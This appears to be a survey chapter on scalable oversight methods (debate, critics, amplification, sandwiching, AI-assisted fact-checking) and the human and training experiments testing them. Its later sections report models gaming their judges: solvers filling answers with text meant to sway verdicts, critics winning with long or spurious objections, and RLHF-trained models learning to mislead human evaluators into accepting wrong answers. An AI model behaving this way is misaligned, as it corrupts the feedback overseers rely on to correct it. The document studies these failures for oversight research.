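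In a debate, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues hope that both will learn to tell the truth, because an opponent can attack a lie. This depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested it only on a toy problem, in which an honest and a dishonest agent took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time.

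In a debate about the flood report, Alice argues that the wall would hold and Bob argues that it would not. Bob quotes the height on page 171 and then the line from the surveyor's table. Alice has to explain the difference, perhaps by claiming that the survey predates a repair, and Bob can challenge her to show the page that mentions the repair. The judge sees only the passages the debaters choose, so the debaters must not be able to invent any.

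The officer no longer has to think of comparing the two pages, because Bob has an incentive to find the comparison. Irving and colleagues see this as an apparent advantage over iterated amplification, but the advantage disappears if developers also train the question-asking model to expose inconsistencies.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form of debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the ratings. One agent solves a mathematics problem, another argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and each agent's reward is its share of the votes, so if six favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The same underlying model plays both solver and critic, and the judge sees what they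 write for it but not their private reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias towards long texts. The critic must therefore have won against many correct solutions, so the central claim did not hold for that judge under those rules.

Irving and colleagues worry that bias may lead a judge who already believes a false statement to reject any argument against it. A dishonest agent might also produce an obfuscated argument, a long one with a flaw that its opponent cannot locate.

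### What a judge could decide in principle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to estimate how much debate could widen the range of problems a judge can settle. They replace the human with a program, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists commonly treat such programs as feasible. The problems H can settle depend on the help it gets.

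| Help for the judge | The answer to question q is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P: a program can solve them in polynomial time |
| One agent offers evidence | there is some evidence x such that H accepts q with x | NP: a program can check the evidence for a yes answer in polynomial time |
| Two agents alternate for a polynomial number of turns | Alice has a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H accepts | PSPACE: a program can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

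The round trip through every town is a problem in NP. PSPACE also contains problems such as working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P, but nobody has proved that the two differ. The theorem is that, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer through debate if both agents play optimally.

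Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499, and Bob disputes it. The judge cannot count them all, but can ask Alice how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her two figures add up to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half the same way. After 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no wrong figure to point to.

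Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how much of a debate the judge has to read. In a procedure called cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob names one step that he considers wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. It takes log₂(*m*) bits to name one of *m* steps, so the judge reads

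log₂(*m*) + 3 bits.

The judge needs to read about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the amount the judge reads needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

These results show that a judge's weakness alone does not prevent it from supervising much stronger agents. However, Irving and colleagues describe the comparison with PSPACE as only an analogy, because their theorem allows the agents unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives conditions under which the agent arguing for the correct answer has the advantage even with limited computing power, but its judge is still a formal procedure.

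A human judge gets tired, misreads things, and may not understand a concept that an argument depends on. Many questions also don't break down, the way counting primes does, into steps that are plainly right or wrong. The case for a flood wall, for example, may rest on several pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues want experiments on whether people can judge debates about such questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between real language models require as little reading as their theory predicts.

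### How much the officer has to read

The next table estimates how many words the officer reads for the flood report, assuming 50 words for each comment, debate statement or question with its answer, and 150 words for each look at the report itself.

| Method | What the officer reads | Words | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | The whole report | 100,000 | 400 |
| Critic | Four comments, and two passages for each | 1,400 | 6 |
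| Iterated amplification | Six questions with the model's answers | 300 | 1 |
| Recursive reward modelling | Five assistants' accounts, with five comments in each, and two passages | 1,550 | 6 |
| Debate | Six statements and two passages | 600 | 2 |

The figures are too rough to rank the methods, but with any of them the officer reads text amounting to less than 2% of the report's length and takes the rest on trust. Amplification needs the least reading here because the officer takes the most on trust, seeing none of the original text and relying on answers that the model learned to give in earlier rounds. In a debate, the officer can trust the unread pages to the extent that Bob would have pointed out anything worse in them.

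The table also leaves out what people read during training. If amplification took 10,000 decompositions at 300 words each, people would have read three million words, the length of 30 such reports. That reading is done once, and the model can then answer questions about any number of reports. The officer, however, has to read again for every report, including sound ones. If a critic always raises an objection, its objections to sound reports will all be false alarms.

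### Assisting human raters or dividing the cases

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs that Google DeepMind tested for checking the facts in answers from its Gemini models. In *rater assistance*, a person sees material from an AI assistant and then makes the decision. In *hybridisation*, people and an AI rate separately, and a rule determines whose rating counts in each case.

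Both designs use the same AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. It can show a rater all of this or only the evidence, which matters because a rater who sees the verdict may simply adopt it.

In hybridisation, the AI fact-checker rates each sentence 50 times. The most common verdict becomes its rating, and the share of valid runs that agree becomes its confidence. If the confidence is above a threshold, the AI's rating stands. Otherwise, people decide by majority vote. With the threshold at 62%, people decided 280 of the 1,918 test sentences. People were less accurate than the AI on the full set (80.6% against 87.7%) but more accurate on those 280 sentences (71.3% against 60.5%), so the combination reached 89.3% accuracy overall.

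This works only if the AI is less confident where it is more likely to be wrong, and if people do not make the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using results on the same sentences, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high. A developer without correct labels could not choose a threshold that way.

Hybridisation leaves people only the cases about which the AI is not confident, whereas critics and debaters help a person judge a case. In this test the AI was confident about 85% of the sentences, and its ratings of those sentences stood even when they were wrong.

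## Do people judge more accurately with AI assistance?

Critics, decomposition and debate all assume that people can recognise a good objection or argument. Researchers have tested this with human judges, mostly through sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a more capable model and the result is scored by experts or against an answer key.

### Sandwiching and its first result

Bowman and colleagues illustrate Ajeya Cotra's proposal with medical advice. A language model has memorised more medical research than any one doctor, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. A group of people with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks. Once the group is satisfied, doctors check the advice. If it falls short, the researchers change the method and the group starts again. The aim is a method reliable enough for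 non-experts to succeed the first time, since nobody could make the final check on a model that surpassed every doctor.

The first experiment, in 2022, was simpler. Participants could chat with the model, an Anthropic chatbot with 52 billion parameters, but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading a story in full. Participants answered 100 questions with the chatbot and a different 100 without it.

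| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Ceiling (estimate for experts; readers with no time limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model scored about ten points higher than either people or the model alone. An individual with the model recovered 55% of the performance gap to the ceiling on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY.

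On MMLU, participants said they asked the model for definitions and single facts before asking about the question as a whole. Some reported asking whether each answer option was true or false in its own new conversation, then looking for contradictions. On QuALITY, participants said they asked for quotations and then searched the story for them.

Each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because that person did better alone than the model. Sandwiching requires a model that outperforms unaided participants, but the exclusions made it harder to see cases where the assistant was no help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which of their strategies worked. People supervising a model more capable than they are would not get this feedback.

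Participants' confidence also rose more than their accuracy. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help. When the confidence of the combined vote was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, the vote was right 81% of the time.

### Did people evaluate the model or defer to it?

People can beat both their own score and the model's by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest, without evaluating any of its output.

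A rough calculation shows that people working with the model could have reached their MMLU score without any skill at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a person knows 43 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 57. They would score about 57%, which is what Bowman's participants scored alone. Now suppose they copy the model on the questions they don't know, and it gets 57% of those right, which was its accuracy on MMLU when asked in the plainest way. Their score rises to about 76%, almost exactly what people with the model achieved. The gain from copying would be smaller if, as is likely, the questions people don't know are also harder for the model.

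In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this strategy in the original transcripts. On MMLU, participants exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model when they ended up with the right answer, and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. They did best on questions where they didn't consult the model. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

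This fits the strategy but doesn't establish it. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would be associated with more mistakes even if the conversations helped. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where the strategy would have been little use because participants had no prior knowledge of the stories. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can get reliable information from an unreliable model, at least when they can check its quotations against the text.

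The strategy also becomes less useful for oversight as models improve. If the model in the example got 95% of all questions right, the person would still correct its mistakes only on the 43 questions they already knew and would accept every mistake on the other 57.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The first version of their paper, also titled *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes one of the experiments in detail. In that experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5 got exactly three of the four right when asked directly. Participants answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again.

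Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model. That is a large improvement, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers. The researchers had even taught them the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants recommended.

Half of the participants had first read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each option. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no reliable benefit. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read the arguments were more accurate than people who hadn't. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result should be tested in another experiment before anyone relies on it. People who had read the arguments also moved less towards the model's answers in general, so the arguments may simply have made them warier.

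People had much more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

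People with this guidance got 73% right, people without it got 74%, and GPT-4 alone got 75%. Each group of 20 participants spent more than 300 hours on research (48 questions at 20 minutes each, or 16 hours per person) but got no more answers right than if they had simply accepted GPT-4's answers.

Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many participants treated finding no evidence against an answer as evidence for it. One, who found a legal question too hard to follow, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

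The guidance was also poor. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A better assistant might have helped more. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about more elaborate ones, such as a debate over several turns.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

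Early debate experiments used stories from QuALITY because researchers could create a gap in knowledge by showing each story to the debaters but not the judge.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a story write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole story, then chose between the two answers. Seeing short passages that a person had picked out from the story made these judges more accurate, but seeing the arguments did not. In a second experiment the same year, the team added a round of counterarguments, and judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them.

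Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Human judges saw only the short quotations from the story that human debaters chose to reveal. The baseline was *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

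Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid. In consultancies, 52% of the errors arose because the adviser had withheld relevant evidence from the judge, and a more skilled adviser might withhold it more successfully. In debates, judges did better with humans than with a less skilled AI, but in consultancies they did worse with humans. If that pattern continued, the case for debate over consultancy would strengthen as models improve.

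Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who couldn't see the story chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Selecting debaters for persuasiveness also made it easier for judges to identify the truth.

Hiding the story from judges makes the results harder to interpret, because a debate can then help in two ways. It can expose a false argument, as its inventors hoped, or it can pass on information from the story. Passing on information doesn't require an opponent. Parrish and colleagues found that selected passages alone improved accuracy, and someone who knows nothing about a story will usually do better after reading the relevant lines, whoever supplies them.

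Quotations also help the judge by establishing what the text says. If a debater quotes a sentence saying that the captain left the ship before the fire, and the judge can be sure the sentence is in the story, the opponent can dispute only what it means. A debate about whether a new drug is safe might offer nothing comparable, because both sides could cite evidence that the judge can read in full and still not understand.

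We therefore learn from the hidden-text experiments about latent knowledge that a model has because it saw something its evaluator didn't, but we learn much less about cases like the one with the drone operator, who has all the range-finder's data but can't interpret it.

### Debate without a hidden text

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on facts that the judges could in principle have known. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they describe five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that it funded research into them and gave up after concluding that they weren't viable.

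Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant picked the statement they thought was true, read one debate and picked again. Carro and colleagues asked them not to look anything up. Other participants had a consultancy instead, in which they could question a single copy of the model that argued for one assigned statement.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
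|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| People who changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| People who changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

After a debate, people who changed their minds were nearly five times as likely to move towards the truth as away from it. After a consultancy, they were about equally likely to move either way, as you would expect if they followed an adviser who was wrong half the time.

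The comparison between the two methods is less certain than the improvement within the debate group. That group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more wrong answers to correct. The final scores differ by about nine points, but the margin of error for groups of this size is roughly 15 points either way.

A score of 57.6% is also low for a choice between two statements. Carro and colleagues gave the same choices to several AI models. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. A person who accepted either model's answer would have done far better than a person who judged a debate. But debate is meant for situations where nobody knows whether the model can be trusted, and the experiment created such a situation by making one debater defend a falsehood.

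The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot. In ordinary consultancy, researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so people who defer to it score about 50%. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it prefers, so people who defer to it score as well as the model does. Open consultancy is closer to how people use chatbots and is a much harder baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

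To test whether people had learned something general about the topic, Carro and colleagues had another 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same technology. They scored 58.4%, close to the score of people who answered the debated question, but not reliably better than guessing.

### Combining several judges

One person's judgment of a debate is noisy, so Carro and colleagues examined group votes. Using judgments they had already collected, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted.

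By simple majority, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score of any method in the study. The two voting rules differed by only two groups out of 72, so there is little reason yet to prefer either. The advantage of voting over a single judge is more plausible, since Bowman's participants and the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind also did better when researchers combined their answers.

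Discussing a debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, small groups of people read a debate and then talked it over online for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% afterwards. When a person instead discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

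Judges' confidence helped somewhat in deciding which judgments to keep. Among people who judged debates, 61.3% were right overall. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A developer who trained a model on those judgments alone would have no labels for most of the cases, probably including the hardest ones.

### When the assistant is wrong

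In Carro's experiments, consultancy raised people's confidence the most but did not improve their accuracy, so an assistant can be convincing without being helpful. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Being persuasive doesn't require making true claims. If evaluators agree with an assistant more often after it improves, it may be giving them better reasons or it may only be better at persuading them. The rate of agreement can't distinguish the two, so researchers have to look separately at the cases in which the assistant is wrong.

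People can misuse an assistant in two ways. *Over-reliance* means following it when it is wrong, and so making mistakes they would not have made alone. *Under-reliance* means failing to benefit from it when it is right. The table uses invented figures to show how the two affect a person's score. The person judges 100 answers and would get 70 right alone. The assistant is right about 80.

| How the person uses the assistant | Correct on the 80 it gets right | Correct on the 20 it gets wrong | Total |
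|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Always follows it | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Usually follows it | 76 | 5 | 81 |
| Uses its evidence and decides alone | 70 | 15 | 85 |

Someone who always follows the assistant scores ten points more than someone who ignores it, but catches none of its mistakes. Someone who usually follows it scores one point more than that, but catches only a quarter of its mistakes. Both would look like successes in a study that reported only the totals. If the assistant and the model under evaluation are the same system, or make the same mistakes, the 20 cases in the third column are the ones the developer needed a human evaluator for.

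Jain and colleagues measured both problems in their study of fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They used the sentences that the AI fact-checker was least confident about, which are the ones hybridisation leaves to people. They ran ten parallel experiments, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the other nine saw a different selection of the AI's material.

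People rated 69.3% of these sentences correctly without help and 73.3% correctly with the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. None of the other eight kinds of help, including those that showed the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, produced a reliable improvement.

This happened because the effect of the assistance depended on whether the AI's verdict was right. People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People who saw only search results and quotations improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, slightly above the 61.5% scored by people with no help.

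So the AI found useful evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion from it, and people used that evidence best when they didn't know the conclusion. This agrees with the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, where people read GPT-4's answer first and then found reasons to believe it. It also agrees with a habit of Bowman's participants, who asked for separate facts before an answer, partly so that a false answer wouldn't influence them.

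Jain and colleagues also tried a simple kind of debate, showing people a full case for calling the sentence accurate and another for calling it inaccurate. This didn't mislead people when the AI was wrong, but it also didn't help them when the AI was right. The two cases together were twice as long as any other kind of help, so people may have stopped reading them. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

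In a later round, several people rated each sentence using the quotations, and the majority was right about 84.5% of these difficult sentences. With these ratings, the accuracy of hybridisation on the full set rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of that gain, because this round was open to people who had taken part before.

When the researchers returned to the same pool of people for a third round, practice had raised unassisted accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer gave a reliable advantage on the difficult sentences, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than having no help. An assistant that helps beginners can therefore hinder them a few weeks later, and a developer who tested it only once would miss this.

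### What these studies can show about models that exceed every expert

All of these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answer. Jain and colleagues expect this to become a serious obstacle as AI improves, because experts whose answers can serve as the standard will be harder to find. For some subjects, such as moral questions, there may be no good standard even now.

A partial solution is to handicap the judge instead of looking for questions that the experts can't answer. Researchers who hide a story from the judge can still read it themselves, so they can score a debate between models of any ability. But the judge lacks only evidence that they would understand if they saw it. A model that exceeded every expert might also use concepts that no judge has learned, and the judge couldn't learn those from a quotation.

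Failures in these experiments generalise more easily than successes. If people with 20 minutes and a search engine can't find GPT-4's mistakes in contract law, which a lawyer could point out, they are unlikely to find mistakes that no lawyer could see, unless they have much better help. A success shows that people can recognise a good argument in a subject that some people understand well enough to write the answer key, not that they could do so in a subject that nobody understands.

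The experiments also measure how often people are misled on questions that researchers chose. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters had to argue for fixed statements, so the results describe the average case, not the worst. A model that could choose its own falsehoods might pick the ones people find easiest to believe, and training against human judges could teach it which ones those are.

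A model's good record creates a further difficulty, even for an evaluator with no bias at all. Suppose that a person's research turns up an apparent problem with half of the model's wrong answers and also, by misunderstanding, with 5% of its right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, an apparent problem means that the answer is probably wrong:

(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 77%.

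If the model is right 99% of the time, the same evidence means much less:

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%.

The person is as good at research as before, but when they find a problem with the model's answer, they should now conclude that they have probably misunderstood something. If they overruled the model every time they found a problem, they would introduce about ten mistakes for every one they corrected. An evaluator needs far fewer false alarms to be useful for checking a model this accurate, and an experiment with a model that is right three times out of four can't show whether any kind of assistance would reduce false alarms enough.

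## Does assisted judgment hold up when a model is trained to satisfy it?

The experiments scored human judges on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes a model's outputs. A mistake that is rare at first can become the model's usual behaviour if the evaluator rates it highly.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen even to a good judge. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge scores each of them 0.8. Nearly all the wrong answers get 0.2, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong and completely convinces the judge, so it gets 1.0. In each round of training, every kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its score.

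| Rounds of training | Average score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 85% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 40 | 0.99 | 6% |

On the model's answers before training, the judge would tell right from wrong 999 times in 1,000. Training on the judge's scores works very well for a few rounds and then ruins the model. The average score never falls, so a developer who sees only the score gets no warning. In real training, a model may never come across the mistake that fools the judge, or it may discover others that were absent at the start.

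### People rating a model that learned to convince them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) looked for this effect in human evaluators. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on human ratings.) On QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. On a second task, another model wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with access to the story, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

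During training, automatic stand-ins for the human evaluators supplied the rewards. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on arguments about the stories and one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests. This crude rule's verdicts correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

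| | Reading, story verdicts | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs people accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs people accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty rewards were the cause.

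However, the experiment had faults that probably enlarged the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that the model lacked the text needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story. Under these conditions, a model can still learn to argue persuasively even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

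Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with general preferences, and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, it learned little but didn't trade accuracy for reward, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading people. The 2024 figures therefore show how often people accept wrong answers from a model that has learned to win approval, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

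### Putting a critic into the training

In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

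Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, it also saw the critique. In the third, which served as an upper bound, a program compared the final answer with the true one. In the first two, the experimenters used the true answers only for measurement, not for training.

They measured the judge by its *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

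MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions that it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The invented figures below show why this score is more useful than plain accuracy. In this example, the solver gets 75 of 100 problems right both early and late in training.

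| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted, out of 75 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 25 | 10 | 22 |
| All solutions accepted | 80% | 96% |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 77% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Late in training, the judge still gets most verdicts right, but only because it accepts almost every solution and most solutions are correct. The solver can no longer learn much from these verdicts about which solutions to avoid. The coefficient also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions.

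In the baseline, the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text meant to sway the verdict rather than solve the problem. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient held steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

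On problems held back from training, the peak accuracies were 72.63% for the baseline, 74.74% for debate and 77.30% for true answers. The performance gap recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The 45% depends on a difference of about two percentage points. If debate's true peak were 73.69%, the bottom of Kenton and colleagues' range, the same calculation would give 23%. They put the probability that debate's true peak is the higher one at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The ceiling also comes from a single training run.

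Comparing peaks also makes the baseline look better than it would in practice. Kenton and colleagues could identify its peak because they had the answers, but a developer without them would not know when to stop training. The developer would probably train past the peak and lose accuracy with the baseline, but would lose little with debate. For work that nobody can grade, debate's steadiness matters more than the two-point difference between the peaks.

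They also tried two remedies besides the critic. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation than the baseline, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

### What the critic learned

Debate trains the critic to influence the judge too. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed when the critic had no word limit and could win with long critiques. They think players trained through debate will likely exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The critic also has the advantage of moving second, because it can fit its objection to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any objection.

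Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced enough for the solver to keep learning. They also leave less room to explain a subtle error, so they may block some of the arguments debate is meant to bring out. Even within the limits, the critic mixed real objections with emphatic language and quibbles about the problem's wording. Debate also takes longer to train. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter, and used only half of each batch of examples to improve the solver.

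In most runs, the critic had instructions to confirm right solutions and raise only faults that mattered. But it earned reward only when the judge doubted the solver, so it stopped conceding that solutions were right and ended up behaving like a critic with openly adversarial instructions. The same pressure from the reward helped when the solver had instructions to give wrong answers. The solver learned to ignore them, and its accuracy reached about the usual peak. This is a mild test, since a bad instruction is probably easier to train away than a bad disposition the model has already learned.

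Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic if the solver improves. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case for a client, guilty or not. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. But the critic's tricks still matter during training, because a false objection that persuades the judge may replace one that identifies a real mistake.

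In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. So the critic had information about the solutions that the judge did not readily accept, even when training rewarded the critic for conveying it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended to stick with its first assessment.

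### Why similar experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment that also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, with a weaker AI as the judge. There too the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge by winning with spurious objections. A solver can improve even while the judge is being exploited. Suppose a critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 10% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is now terrible, but it still accepts right solutions twice as often as wrong ones, so training still favours right ones. That would stop if the critic became equally effective against both.

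Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems explains much of the difference. The other experiment used easier problems, on which the solver and judge were both already close to their best. Its developers restricted the solver's private reasoning, which left the solver room to improve, so some of its gain in accuracy may have come from learning to work within that restriction. When most solutions are already right, a critic has few real mistakes to find, so it may earn most of its reward from spurious objections.

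The judge's own ability matters as well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, without training any of them. Compared with open consultancy, adding a critic made the judge clearly better in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The gains were between 7 and 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which is more useful for training than recognising right ones because accepting a wrong answer rewards a mistake.

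In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written. One of these judges checked the answers itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. An assistant can make an evaluator less careful without making it more accurate.

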